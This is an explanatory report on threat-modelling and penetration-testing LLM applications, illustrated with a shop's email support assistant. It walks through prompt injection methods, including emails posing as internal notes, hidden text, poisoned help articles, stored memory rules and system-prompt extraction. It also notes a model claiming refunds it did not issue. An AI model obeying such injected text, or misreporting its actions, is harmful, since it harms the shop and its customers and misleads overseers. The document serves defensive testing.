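For systems at massive scale, Microsoft sets priority by impact rather than by impact multiplied by likelihood, because a one-in-a-million failure may happen thousands of times a day. It uses likelihood to choose the response, with automated controls for frequent failures and perhaps human review for rare but severe ones. Multiplying the two can rank a severe threat below a minor one. On the STRIDE-AI scale, if the shop gives the theft of its whole customer list an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 1, the theft scores 5, which is low. Rude replies with an impact of 2 and a likelihood of 5 score 10, which is medium.

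Microsoft's argument from scale applies only weakly to a shop this small, but an attacker can repeat an attempt as often as they like. If an email works once in 100 tries and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 emails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A low success rate per email is therefore poor evidence of a low risk. The team also can't decide where to start by ranking on impact alone, because half of the shop's ten threats are high-impact.

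### Categories and layers

All ten threats fit the original STRIDE categories, which supports Shostack's view that STRIDE still applies to the system around a model. But most of the threats came from the lists of channels and tools, not from the categories.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz adapt the categories to AI. Tampering becomes the poisoning of data or models, information disclosure becomes model inversion (recovering training data by querying the model), and elevation of privilege becomes alignment bypass, such as a jailbreak. This may help a company that trains its own models, but the shop rents one, and its worst leak is through the lookup tool. The original information disclosure category describes that leak better than model inversion does, so a team that used only the adapted table could overlook it.

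MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome) divides the system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, argues that STRIDE lacks the scope for data poisoning, unpredictable agents and interactions between agents, and lists typical threats for each MAESTRO layer. The threats to evaluation and observability include data leaking through logs and dashboards. This is relevant to the shop because the obvious way to find out who caused a refund is to log everything that customers write.

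In *Taking Maestro in Stride*, the security consultancy Bishop Fox compares the two approaches on an agent that books business flights. In the simplest version, the agent only reads an internal database for an employee. Replacing it with an ordinary program barely changes the threats, so STRIDE is enough. Once the agent calls airlines' systems and the company's approval process, Bishop Fox works through all seven MAESTRO layers. One threat it finds is that an airline's response could contain an instruction to skip an approval. For the full company setting, it recommends using both methods and treating the agent as a possible insider threat, which is close to NCC Group's position.

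The layers are more reliable for finding threats than for classifying them. Leath and Huang place prompt injection in layer 1, while Bishop Fox places the airline's injected response in layer 7. Bishop Fox also discusses an agent with too many permissions under layer 6 in one example and layer 4 in another. *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which the Cloud Security Alliance opened for peer review in June, changes the scheme to ten layers in three domains, so threat models that sort findings by layer number will need remapping.

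### The lethal trifecta

By Willison's quick test, an agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The original support assistant has all three. Willison advises users who mix tools themselves to avoid this combination, and dismisses filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security.

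The redesigned assistant still meets all three conditions in a sense, because it holds a customer's record, reads an outsider's email and sends replies. The data is protected because the reply goes to the person the data is about. A team that uses the test should therefore ask whose data could reach whom.

The third condition, a way to send data out, is easy to underestimate. nccdavid imagines a service that reads a joke and answers only "funny" or "unfunny". An attacker can submit text that makes the answer depend on one letter of the system prompt at a time, and reconstruct the whole prompt from the replies. The test also covers only data theft. The stranger who tricks the assistant into a refund needs neither private data nor a way to send it out, so a system can pass the test and still lose money.

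### Nine dimensions for describing an attack

The claim that a system is "resistant to prompt injection" is too vague to compare with a threat model. In November 2026 Chang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, proposed nine dimensions, each with two values, for describing an indirect injection. They included a dimension only if changing its value affects which defences work.

| Dimension | Values | Why it matters for a defence |
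|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted or trusted source | Limits on outsiders' text don't cover a poisoned help article |
| Fragmentation | One payload or several | A filter that reads emails separately may miss an attack split between two |
| Presentation visibility | Visible to the user or hidden | A clerk can't object to text that the screen doesn't show |
| Instruction interpretability | Readable directly, or only after decoding or translation | The model may understand an encoding that the filter or the clerk doesn't |
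| Conditionality | Unconditional, or waiting for a condition | A test that doesn't meet the condition finds nothing |
| Agent state modification | One-off, or a lasting change to memory or settings | Deleting the email leaves the stored rule in place |
| Topic relation | Unrelated or related to the user's task | A fixed plan may block an unrelated action but not a false total on the right invoice |
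| Intended effect | Changes which actions run, or only their details and the wording of answers | An expected payment can go to the wrong account |
| Original-task completion | Disrupts or preserves the user's task | A user who gets the right answer has no reason to complain |

The labels describe what the attacker intends, so they stay the same when a model behaves differently between runs. They also depend on the system, including its rules about which sources to trust.

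An attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot shows why one label isn't enough to classify a prompt injection. A document about Albert Einstein contained instructions that made the assistant summarise it correctly and then ask whether the summary had helped. If the user answered yes or no, the assistant would store a malicious rule in memory. The attack was conditional, changed the agent's state and preserved the user's task. Restricting what untrusted documents can do in the current session wouldn't necessarily stop the stored rule.

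Chang and colleagues suggest that application developers first mark which values an attacker could reach in their system, then look for any that no available defence is claimed to cover. The shop's fixed memory fields rule out stored instructions. That leaves attacks that come from a trusted source, change only the wording of answers and preserve the task. For example, a poisoned help article could add a false telephone number for the refunds desk to otherwise correct replies, and the link filter wouldn't catch it. The shop could also check telephone numbers against a list, but it can't check every sentence that way.

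The dimensions leave out direct injection and are not claimed to be complete. They fit a support mailbox imperfectly, because three of them compare the attack with a task that the user has authorised, and here the customer's email contains both the request and any attack. So far they have been more useful for exposing gaps than for closing them. Nine existing benchmarks together miss 13% of the possible pairs of values.

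### Evidence that the methods work

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz ran the experiment closest to the support mailbox. Their chatbot, built on the small open model Llama-3-8b, answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They tested it with 50 hostile prompts, ten in each of five categories, and ran each prompt three times. Two reviewers judged the responses, counting an attack as successful if the chatbot strayed from its job, revealed its system prompt or produced prohibited content. The overall success rate fell from 80% to 15% after the researchers stripped markup from retrieved documents and wrapped emails in tags. The rate for injection through retrieved documents fell from 75% to 10%.

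The percentages are probably rounded, since 30 runs per category can't give exactly 75% or 15%. More importantly, the experiment measured the effect of tags and stripped markup, which a team could have added without a threat model. The method did identify injection through emails as a serious threat, but its checklist already included OWASP's list, which has prompt injection at the top. The researchers describe no new attacks designed to get around the tags. They also describe no tools connected to the chatbot, so when it wrote that it had made an angry customer an administrator, the customer's access may not have changed. They acknowledge that a single sandbox test is a major limitation.

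Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, calculated risks for a healthcare assistant without attacking it. They drew attack-defence trees, diagrams with an attacker's goal at the root, the steps towards it on the branches, and defences attached to the steps. Each step has an exploitability score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry's standard severity scale:

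E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors measure how close the attacker must be (attack vector), how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires, and whether a user has to do something. The highest possible score is 3.89. For most steps, Nagaraja and Bahsi took the factors from a published vulnerability that resembles the step. When an attacker has several alternatives, the tree takes the highest score, since the attacker will choose the easiest. For prompt injection, the attacker must first gain control of what reaches the model, scored E(P), and then deliver the injection, scored E(V). The path's score is min(E(P), E(V)) because the harder step limits the whole path.

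| Controls | E(P), gaining control of the input | E(V), injecting | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Harden one way of gaining control | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 |
| Harden all five ways | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Harden only the injection step | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Harden all five ways and add human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

In the third row, the injection score falls even though no safeguard targets injection directly, because the method assumes that injecting is harder when most ways of gaining control are hard. In the last row, human approval doesn't lower the score any further because the other step already limits the path. This helps a team avoid adding a second safeguard for the same reduction, although Nagaraja and Bahsi still see value in approval as a fail-safe.

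These numbers are calculated from assumptions. For example, separating instructions from data with delimiters is assumed to raise the attack complexity from low to high, but nobody tested whether it does. The scores also separate threats poorly, since 13 of the 15 paths in the study have the same overall severity of 7.5 out of 10. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to their focus on systems that attackers can reach over a network and to the coarse steps of the CVSS scale. They advise using the scores to compare defences.

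The tree would lead the shop to different controls. Anyone can email the support address, so E(P) stays at 3.89 whatever the shop does about passwords and devices. The calculation also holds the impact of a successful attack constant, so limiting whose data the assistant can see would not change the result.

The evidence for MAESTRO consists of demonstrations. Leath and Huang report that their scanner took about three seconds to find 24 assets, 169 data flows and 9 threats in a sample agent. They also say that teams using the tool consistently change how they write code, but give no figures for this. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, built a prototype network-monitoring agent and applied MAESTRO's seven layers to it themselves. Bishop Fox's flight-booking agent and the examples from Microsoft and NCC Group are illustrations.

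None of these works compares teams that used a method with teams that didn't. In *ThreMoLIA*, Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) wrote that there was no agreed benchmark for judging a threat model and that nobody had tested methods for LLM applications empirically in industry. They planned to compare their tool, which uses a language model to draft the threat model, with the tools their industrial partner already used. In an early trial, they gave ChatGPT a description of a simple application, and its response was a question about which framework they wanted.

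When the people who invented a method demonstrate it, they usually choose the system and already know what kind of flaw they are looking for. Their success shows that the method can describe such a flaw, but not that another team would find it with the same method or that an experienced engineer with a whiteboard would have missed it. Threats that the demonstration overlooked don't appear in the results, so 9 threats in 169 data flows could be a thorough list or a poor one. A fair comparison would give several teams the same application with planted flaws, have half of them use the method, and count the flaws found, the false alarms and the hours spent. Even that would measure only how well the method finds flaws the organisers had thought of.

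## Checklists and penetration tests

The shop's threat model lists ten threats and the code that should stop each one. A penetration tester checks whether the code does so by sending emails and calling tools as an attacker might. OWASP and other organisations have published lists of risks to look for and procedures for the tests. Much of this is familiar from testing ordinary software, but an email that fails once can succeed the next time, so the tester also has to send it repeatedly and count how often it succeeds.

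### The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of AI security experts with the third edition of its list. They voted on the ranking, as in earlier years, but this edition is the first to also count recorded incidents. The vote makes up three quarters of the ranking and the incidents one quarter, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti. Prompt injection ranks first because of the vote, since incident counts alone would have pushed it off the list. The ranking is therefore mostly expert opinion, and some of the project's sponsors sell AI security products.

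A tester has to turn each entry into a question about a particular application. For the support assistant, the questions might be these.

| 2026 entry | The risk | A question for the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Text changes the model's behaviour against the developer's intentions | Can a stranger's email cause a refund? |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Private data reaches a channel that nobody authorised | Do replies, tool calls or logs contain another customer's data? |
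| 3. Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its task needs | What else can the service account do? |
| 4. Supply chain | Someone has tampered with a model, dataset or software component | Where does the code that opens attachments come from? |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | An attacker corrupts data that the system learns from or retrieves | Can an outsider get text into a help article? |
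| 6. Unbounded consumption | An attacker triggers expensive computation at little cost | What is the most that one email can cost the shop? |
| 7. Misinformation | A person or program acts on a wrong but credible output | Does the assistant promise refunds that the rules don't allow? |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | Outsiders obtain instructions or tool descriptions | Would the system prompt help an attacker who had read it? |
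| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the similarity search that picks text for the model | Can a customer's question bring up an article for staff only? |
| 10. Improper output handling | Another program uses the model's output without checking it | Does the staff's mail viewer run markup from a reply? |

HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a company that trains penetration testers, reports that OWASP begins its advice on prompt injection by admitting that no reliable prevention exists. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary, OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and where its output may go. OWASP also recommends Willison's lethal trifecta as a check before deployment. A tester who follows this advice will spend less time showing that the model can be fooled and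 more time finding out what happens once it is.

The list covers models that are components of an application. OWASP's separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, covers models that call tools and carry memory between sessions. The support assistant does both, so its tester needs both lists. The tester should also record the edition used. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 list and now means unbounded consumption, so an old finding can easily end up under the wrong heading.

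### Guides that describe the tests

The OWASP AI Testing Guide goes beyond a list of risks and explains how to look for them. This community project reached version 1.0 in November 2025. It has 32 tests: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for the infrastructure and five for the data. Direct and indirect prompt injection have a test each. Other tests cover biased content, toxic output and explainability, because the guide is about whether people can trust an AI system in general. A tester with a few days for the support assistant might start with indirect injection, sensitive data leaks, the limits on agentic behaviour, and misuse of the tools.

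Red teaming is a broader exercise in which a team plays the adversary and pursues a goal by whatever route works. In January 2025, OWASP published a Gen AI Red Teaming Guide for data scientists, lawyers and ethics staff as well as security engineers. Its newer GenAI Red Teaming Manual is closer to a penetration tester's routine. According to OWASP's *Resources Library*, the manual has eight phases, including planning, reconnaissance, mapping the attack surface, exploitation, persistence and impact assessment. Testing for persistence is easy to forget on a chatbot. On the original support assistant, it would mean checking whether a sentence planted in the memory notes still affects replies a week later.

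Technical specification TS 104 223 from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, sets baseline cyber security requirements for AI models and systems. David C aligned the NCSC's advice on prompt injection with it under four headings: awareness among developers and security staff, secure design, making attacks harder, and monitoring. A tester can check monitoring directly. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to hone an attack, so failed tool calls may be an early warning. If a tester causes 200 failed calls in an afternoon and nobody at the organisation asks about them, that belongs in the report.

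The AI Exchange, another OWASP project, has the most detailed procedure for testing for prompt injection. Its *AI security testing* breaks the test into nine steps, from collecting attacks to rerunning them after changes.

### Choosing the attacks

Suppose the shop has built the redesigned assistant. It sees one email thread and the sender's own record, replies only to the address on that record, and requests refunds by order number alone. The tester needs written permission, a spending limit (long emails cost the shop money) and a copy of the assistant with the production model, prompts, tools and permissions. The copy holds invented customers, including Anna and Ben, who both have accounts and orders. Ben's street has a name that appears nowhere else.

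The first step is to collect known attacks from public repositories or a testing tool, and to check that they cover the main strategies, such as overriding instructions, imitating a trusted role and encoding the text. OWASP advises removing attacks from the test if the owner would accept their success, but keeping them in case the owner's view changes. For example, the shop probably doesn't mind if someone gets its assistant to write a poem.

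The remaining attacks are generic, so the second step is to tailor them to the application. This takes creativity and an understanding of the business. The tester asks the model for what a thief would want from this shop, in the form its own staff would use, rather than making a generic request, such as one for its instructions. The note from the "refunds team" is therefore a better test than any phrase in a public collection. The threat model supplies most of the goals.

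In the third step, the tester pairs every attack with a detector, so that a program can run the whole test.

| Goal | Route | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| A refund for a parcel that has arrived | Email from Anna, written as an internal note | Any new refund in the test payment system |
| Ben's address | Email from Anna | Ben's street name in any outgoing email |
| Influence over another customer's session | Anna's delivery instructions | A marker phrase from those instructions in the logged input of Ben's sessions |
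| A false link in replies to everyone | A help article | Any link in outgoing email that leads outside the shop's website |
| A stored instruction | Email from Anna | Any memory note with more than an order number, a date and a category |

None of these detectors relies on the model's account of its actions, because a model may write that it has issued a refund when it hasn't, or issue one without mentioning it. When an attack aims at an action, OWASP considers detection further downstream usually more effective than scanning the model's output. In its example, a support ticket contains hidden white text that requests a database password, and the detector checks for a call to the password tool followed by any call that sends data out. OWASP also gives a much cruder example, in which a request for someone's phone number counts as successful if the answer contains any series of digits. In the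 shop's mailbox, that detector would flag every order number.

### Sending them by the same route as real email

The fourth step covers indirect injection, and the attack has to enter the way the untrusted data would, if necessary through a special testing interface that follows the same path. Pasting attacks straight into the model is quick and needs no mail server, but OWASP advises against it because the test would then skip the filters and the code that handles the text before and after the model.

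To test the support assistant, the tester sends real emails from an outside address to the test mailbox. Each message passes through the mail server, the code that converts markup to text, the attachment reader and the prompt assembly. These steps sometimes make an attack easier, for example when the converter turns white text on a white background into ordinary text. The tester also enters delivery instructions containing a line break on Anna's account page, to see whether the parameter smuggling that nccdavid described works.

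An attack through a help article can fail at the search or at the model, so each needs its own test. The tester first publishes a harmless article with a marker phrase and checks that the search finds it for a realistic question, then tests whether the model follows planted text. Without the first test, a search failure could be mistaken for the model resisting the attack. OWASP also suggests planting text in documents that should rank low, because search systems sometimes return them anyway. It further suggests checking that a deleted article disappears from the index and any cache as well as from the website.

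The fifth step adds variations, such as synonyms, other encodings and changed formatting, to test whether the filters detect the attack or only its usual wording. OWASP gives the result little weight when the harm is severe. An attacker needs little effort to get past a filter that stops the original but misses the twentieth variation, and free tools reduce that effort further.

In the sixth step, the tester runs every test several times. Single emails and long threads need separate runs, because a model that resists injected instructions in one message may follow them after ten. With the shop's assistant, a sender can also fake the earlier part of a thread by editing the quoted messages.

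In the seventh and eighth steps, the tester looks at what each successful attack achieved, and the test fails if the shop can't accept that harm, given how likely someone is to try it. OWASP tells testers to assume that attackers know every attack in the set. For an indirect injection, the likelihood then depends on whether the attacker can get the text in unnoticed. Anyone can send an email, but a help article needs a second person's approval, so the same attack is more worrying by email. An alert can also change the result if staff would respond before the damage is done.

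The ninth step is to repeat the test regularly, at least before each deployment, with an updated set of attacks. This matters more with a rented model, because the provider may retire a version and the shop then has to test its replacement.

The tester should also send ordinary mail throughout. If Anna's genuine report of a lost parcel no longer produces a refund, the defences are blocking legitimate requests as well as attacks.

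### Testing the tools without the model

OWASP also recommends leaving the model out of some tests altogether. The tester writes tool calls by hand and sends them to the code that normally receives them from the model. In a session that belongs to Anna, the tester could try:

1. a refund for Ben's order
2. a refund for a parcel that the courier lists as delivered
3. two refunds for the same lost parcel, sent at the same moment
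4. a reply with an extra field that names another recipient
5. a memory note with a sentence in place of the category

The code should refuse all of these except one of the two simultaneous refunds. Apart from timing problems like the one in the third test, ordinary code gives the same answer every time, so a few runs are enough. If the code never accepts a refund for Ben's order in Anna's session, no wording of an email can obtain one through that tool. If the code accepts one, that is a finding, even if no email has yet led the model to request it. Rules that exist only in the system prompt fail these tests because no code enforces them.

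The tester should also query the help article index directly with a customer's permissions and look for articles meant for staff. OWASP counts it as a failure if the search returns one, even if the model does not use it.

Testing two other parts of the system requires people or conventional tools. A tester can give the clerk who approves refunds a convincing false story, or send 80 routine requests followed by a bad one to see whether the clerk starts approving them automatically. The attachment reader and the search service may also have ordinary software flaws such as SQL injection.

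### What a clean result proves

Suppose the tester runs an attack 50 times and it never succeeds. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual way to bound p is to find the value at which a clean result would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 50 this gives an upper bound of about 5.8%, so a success rate just below that is still compatible with the result at the 95% level. For larger n the bound is close to 3/n.

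An attacker may make more attempts than the tester did. At a success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 63%. The table below therefore gives the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at the highest success rate that each clean result allows.

| Clean runs | Highest success rate still compatible | Attacker's chance in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
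| 10 | 25.9% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The last column is a worst case, and the real rate may well be zero. But a tester needs about 3,000 clean runs to rule out a 10% chance that an attacker who sends 100 emails succeeds. If the attack could steal a customer list, removing the tool it relies on takes less work than running that many tests.

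When an attack succeeds in only some runs, the report should give the count and a confidence interval for the success rate. Three successes in 50 runs is a rate of 6%, with an exact 95% interval of about 1% to 17%. Two assistants with rates of 6% and 12% in tests of this size may be equally secure.

### Repeats, fixed sets and adaptive attackers

The formula assumes independent runs. The model picks its words partly at random, so 50 runs of one email are independent tests of that email's success rate, but testers learn almost nothing from them about other emails. If the developer has set the model to always pick the most likely token, the 50 runs are nearly identical.

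Survey statisticians have a correction for this problem, which arises whenever they interview several members of one household. With n runs in total, m repeats of each email, and a correlation ρ between two runs of the same email, the test is worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. Take 40 emails with 25 repeats each, 1,000 runs in all, without a single success. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 77 independent runs, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 3.8%. If an email either always works or never does, ρ is 1, and the test is worth only its 40 emails, with a bound of about 7%. A clean result gives the tester no way to estimate ρ, so the report should state the number of different emails as well as the number of runs. It is usually better to write more emails than to repeat the old ones.

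Averages also hide how well the most effective attacks work. Suppose the assistant promises an undeserved refund in 70 of those 1,000 runs, or 7%, and 62 of the 70 come from three emails. Together, those three succeed 83% of the time, and an attacker who finds one of them has no reason to use the other 37.

Even a large and varied set contains only attacks that somebody has already written. The bound applies to new emails only if the attacker picks them in the same way as the tester did. An adaptive attacker instead reads the assistant's reply, changes the email and tries again, and may know which filter the shop bought. The shop's developers, or the company that trained the model, may also have used the same public collection to tune their defences, in which case a clean result mostly shows that the tuning worked on those examples.

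### How much an automated suite finds

In *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington, Jannawar (2026) compared a fixed set of prompts with attacks that adapt. The fixed set has 279 prompts from hacking competitions, an industry red-teaming contest and research papers. A second model, GPT-4o, labels each response as a success, a possible success or a failure.

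Jannawar built three targets to attack. Target A is a chatbot with basic safety instructions. Target B adds explicit instructions to resist injection, and Target C is B with a search over documents, some of which are restricted.

| Target | Successes and possible successes | Rate in the thesis | Rate among prompts that applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 111 | 39.8% | 56% of 197 |
| B | 38 | 13.6% | 19% of 197 |
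| C | 56 | 20.1% | 22% of 249 |

The last column differs because 82 of the prompts attack a document search, which A and B don't have, and 30 others didn't apply to C. Dividing by all 279 counts prompts that could never have worked as if the target had resisted them. This mistake is common with automated suites, and it makes a system look more secure the fewer of the prompts apply to it.

These figures need some caution. In the heading for the overall results, Jannawar calls them "expected" detection rates, and much of the discussion, including the comparison with manual testing, consists of expectations. The labels for target C add up to only 99 responses. Jannawar also reports that human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 94.5% of 91 sampled responses, and that none of the disagreements were between success and failure. However, the notes on the disagreements include two responses that GPT-4o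 labeled as successes and a human changed to failures.

The adaptive part borrows from fuzzing, in which a program mutates inputs and keeps those that produce interesting behaviour. In each round, the tool sends up to 20 prompts and scores the responses from 0 to 1. It keeps the best prompts and has GPT-4o rewrite them, guided by the scores. A score of 0.85 counts as a breakthrough. The tool achieved a breakthrough against all three targets, in the third round for A, the fifth for B and the fourth for C.

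Jannawar concludes that evolved attacks find weaknesses that a fixed set misses. That is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it, because there was only one run per target and the fixed set had already succeeded against all three. Jannawar mentions other targets that resisted every fixed prompt but were mostly vulnerable to evolved ones, without saying how many there were. The score is an uncertain measure of harm, because it rewards responses that contain no refusal phrases and that match patterns such as "password" or "system prompt".

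The simplest detector in the thesis is also the most convincing. Jannawar hid ten marker strings in the restricted documents behind target C, and four appeared in the chatbot's answers. Checking whether a marker has leaked doesn't require a second model as a judge.

None of the three targets has tools. Jannawar notes that excessive agency can be detected only in a live system with recorded tool calls, and that tests of this kind cannot cover the supply chain or the training data. On the support assistant, the suite would detect rude, false or indiscreet replies, but it would not detect the assistant issuing a refund.

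### Rating severity

After a penetration test, the organization has to decide which successful attacks to fix first. Microsoft publishes a severity scale for flaws in its own AI products, often called a bug bar, which rates a prompt injection by its effect and by how much the victim has to do. An injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without any action by the victim. It is Important if the victim first has to click something. Microsoft lists injections that only influence the model's output separately, and also considers how easy an attack is to carry out.

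On the original support assistant, the email that obtained another customer's address would be Critical, because nobody has to open or approve anything. A poisoned help article that adds a link to a fake login page would be Important, because the customer has to click it. The refund email is harder to rate because the assistant performs a privileged action without any clicks, but on the shop's behalf, and the loss is under $50 each time. A small shop might rate it lower than Microsoft would, or higher if a thousand such refunds would go unnoticed.

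OWASP suggests other factors for agents: how far they can act without supervision, and whether the effect lasts beyond the session, can spread to other agents, or can be undone. These factors distinguish cases that Microsoft's scale groups together. For example, the shop can take back a mistaken refund but can't recall an email containing a customer's address.

Security teams disagree about injections that have no such effect. Microsoft's definition requires a "specific security impact", while OWASP's definition covers any input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend. HackerDNA warns testers that many bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, exclude model behaviour or accept an injection only with proof that it affects a connected system.

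System prompts are the clearest example of this disagreement. Microsoft doesn't consider extracting one a vulnerability. OWASP gives hidden context exposure its own entry on the list, though Invicti reports that OWASP's ratings for it start at "informational" and reach "critical" only when the exposure leads to something worse. Jannawar says a leaked system prompt needs immediate action, and in one test the leaked prompt contained an administrator's password. But the flaw there was putting the password in the prompt. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover hidden text and to keep credentials out of it, according to SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications*.

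Without a requirement to show impact, every report on an LLM application would contain the same finding, and no developer could ever close it, because someone can probably get almost any language model to write something its developer didn't intend. But an injection that has no impact now may have one later. An assistant that only answers questions today may get a refund tool next month, and the developer who adds it will want to know that strangers' emails steer the model. The shop could record such an injection as a property of the system, with a low rating and a note that anyone who adds a tool must look at it again.

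Of Jannawar's 279 prompts, 30 test for misinformation and 10 for off-topic answers. Microsoft would treat most successes among those as content issues, if it handled them at all. Two testers using different definitions of a vulnerability could therefore run the same suite on the same chatbot and report very different numbers of vulnerabilities.

### Writing the test report

OWASP asks for steps to reproduce each finding and the rate at which it recurs, because a single pass or fail means little when the model's output varies from run to run. It also asks testers to report the categories they didn't test, and treats those gaps as findings. Respan, which sells a testing tool, advises deciding before the test which categories the tester can test, since some require access to the build process and can't be assessed by talking to the model.

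For the redesigned assistant, the central part of the report might look like this, with invented results.

| Surface | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund tool | Five refund calls by hand, in Anna's session | The code refused all five |
| Refunds requested by email | 40 emails, 25 runs each | No refunds; the code rejected 112 calls |
| Another customer's address | 40 emails, 25 runs each | None in 1,000 runs; the application never loaded Ben's record |
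| Promises in replies | 40 emails, 25 runs each | 70 false promises, 62 of them from three emails |
| Staff response | The 112 rejected calls | No alert |
| Instructions hidden in images | None | Untested |
| Clerk's approval of refunds | None | Untested |

The emails fooled the model into making the 112 rejected calls, but the code blocked the refunds. A report that listed only completed attacks would have missed this. The shop would not have known that a programmer could let such emails trigger refunds by removing one check while tidying up the refund code.

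## Code review and static analysis

A colleague usually reviews that programmer's change before it goes live. The colleague sees one deleted line and has to know that only this line kept strangers' emails from triggering refunds. Automated tools can help reviewers trace the route from an email to a refund, but the route passes through a model, which has no source code for the tools to read.

### Guidance for development teams

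In February 2026 Microsoft extended its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) to cover AI. The SDL is the set of security practices its product teams follow from design to release. Microsoft now lists prompts, plugins, retrieved data, model updates, memory states and external APIs as entry points for unsafe input. An ordinary code review covers only some of these. On the support assistant, a reviewer can read the change that adds a tool or rewords the system prompt. A new memory note never goes through review, and a model update may appear only as a changed version number.

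The extended lifecycle has six focus areas: threat modelling, observability, memory protection, agent identity and permissions, model publishing, and shutdown mechanisms. Microsoft promised practical guidance on each in the following months. The announcement contains nothing that a reviewer could check code against, which Microsoft presents as deliberate. It argues that security policy fails when teams mechanically tick off requirements, and that AI systems vary too much for rigid ones. It says engineers should instead get examples of good solutions, explanations of why they work, and reusable patterns.

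A flexible requirement is reasonable for a company with hundreds of products, since the shop's rule about courier data would be useless to a team building a flight-booking agent, but it is also harder to fail. Microsoft gives no figures on whether teams that follow the extended lifecycle ship fewer flaws.

### Questions for the developers

The University of Illinois' *Cybersecurity, Large Language Model (LLM) Code Review Discussion Questions*, updated in July 2026, follows the 2025 edition of OWASP's list. When a development team at the university requests a review, the security team typically starts by discussing the questions with the lead and senior developers.

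Some of them work well on the support assistant, provided that the reviewer insists on answers that point to code.

| Question from the list | A useful answer for the support assistant |
|---|---|
| What controls prevent malicious prompts from proceeding? | None reliably, so here is the code behind each tool |
| How is privileged access enforced? | The function that compares the order with the sender's record, by file and line |
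| What dangerous actions can the LLM perform? | Refund a lost parcel without a clerk; write to a customer in the shop's name |
| What unauthorized actions are tested before each release? | The refund calls that the penetration tester wrote by hand |
| What is being done to detect prompt injection attempts? | An alert when the code rejects more than a few tool calls a day |

The entry on output handling is weaker. It gives good examples, in which a program passes the model's output to a system shell, displays it as a web page, or runs it as a database query. But its questions cover only privacy filters, anonymous training data, monitoring and logs. A reviewer should also ask which functions receive the model's output and what each of them checks before using it.

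A discussion also reveals only what the developers know. A developer who forgets that the assistant reads delivery instructions will say in good faith that emails are the only outside text it reads. The reviewer then has to trace the data through the code to find the missed input.

### An email on its way to the database

Taint analysis automates this tracing. The tool has a list of sources, where untrusted data enters the program, and a list of sinks, where such data could do harm. It follows this data through assignments and function calls and reports every path that reaches a sink without an adequate check.

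Suppose the shop adds an order search to its assistant. Customers rarely quote an order number, and write about "the blue lamp I bought in March" instead. A developer asks the model to turn the email into a search condition, and the program runs it:

```python
prompt = TEMPLATE.format(name=mail.sender_name, email=mail.body)
condition = model.complete(prompt)
rows = db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE " + condition)
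```

The program fills the template's two placeholders with the sender's display name and the body of the email. Unlike a placeholder in a database query, a prompt placeholder only marks where the text goes and does not protect against injection.

| Stage | In the code | What a tool can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Email text | `mail.body` | It is a source, if the tool's list includes the mail library |
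| Prompt placeholder | `email=mail.body` | Ordinary code copies the text, so the prompt is tainted |
| Model call | `model.complete(prompt)` | Nothing, because the computation happens inside the model |
| Model output | `condition` | Unknown |
| Database query | `db.execute(...)` | It is a sink, because the text becomes part of a command |

When a static analysis tool reaches an ordinary function call, it uses a dataflow summary, a record of which inputs influence the result. It derives the summary from the function's code or takes it from a library. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* that a call to a language model has no such summary. The data passes from the programming language (PL) into natural language (NL) and comes back as code, a table or a tool call.

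A static analysis tool that stops tracking data at the model call misses attacks that pass through the model. For example, a stranger could ask in plain words for everyone's orders, the model could write a query condition that every order meets, and the database would return them all. According to Xu, Cheng and colleagues, the widely used tools CodeQL and Semgrep lose any flow that passes through a model because they treat its output as opaque and never as a source of untrusted data.

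The other assumption is that every input taints every output. A tool that assumes this misses nothing at the model call, but reviewers have to dismiss many false alarms. Xu, Cheng and colleagues took 62 Python files that call a model and contain a dangerous function, and paired each prompt placeholder with each such function, which gave 353 pairs. Three reviewers judged that an attacker who controlled the placeholder could get content through to the function in 110 of the pairs. A tool that flags all 353 is therefore right only 31.2% of the time and raises more than two false alarms for every real one.

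### From the model's output to a dangerous function

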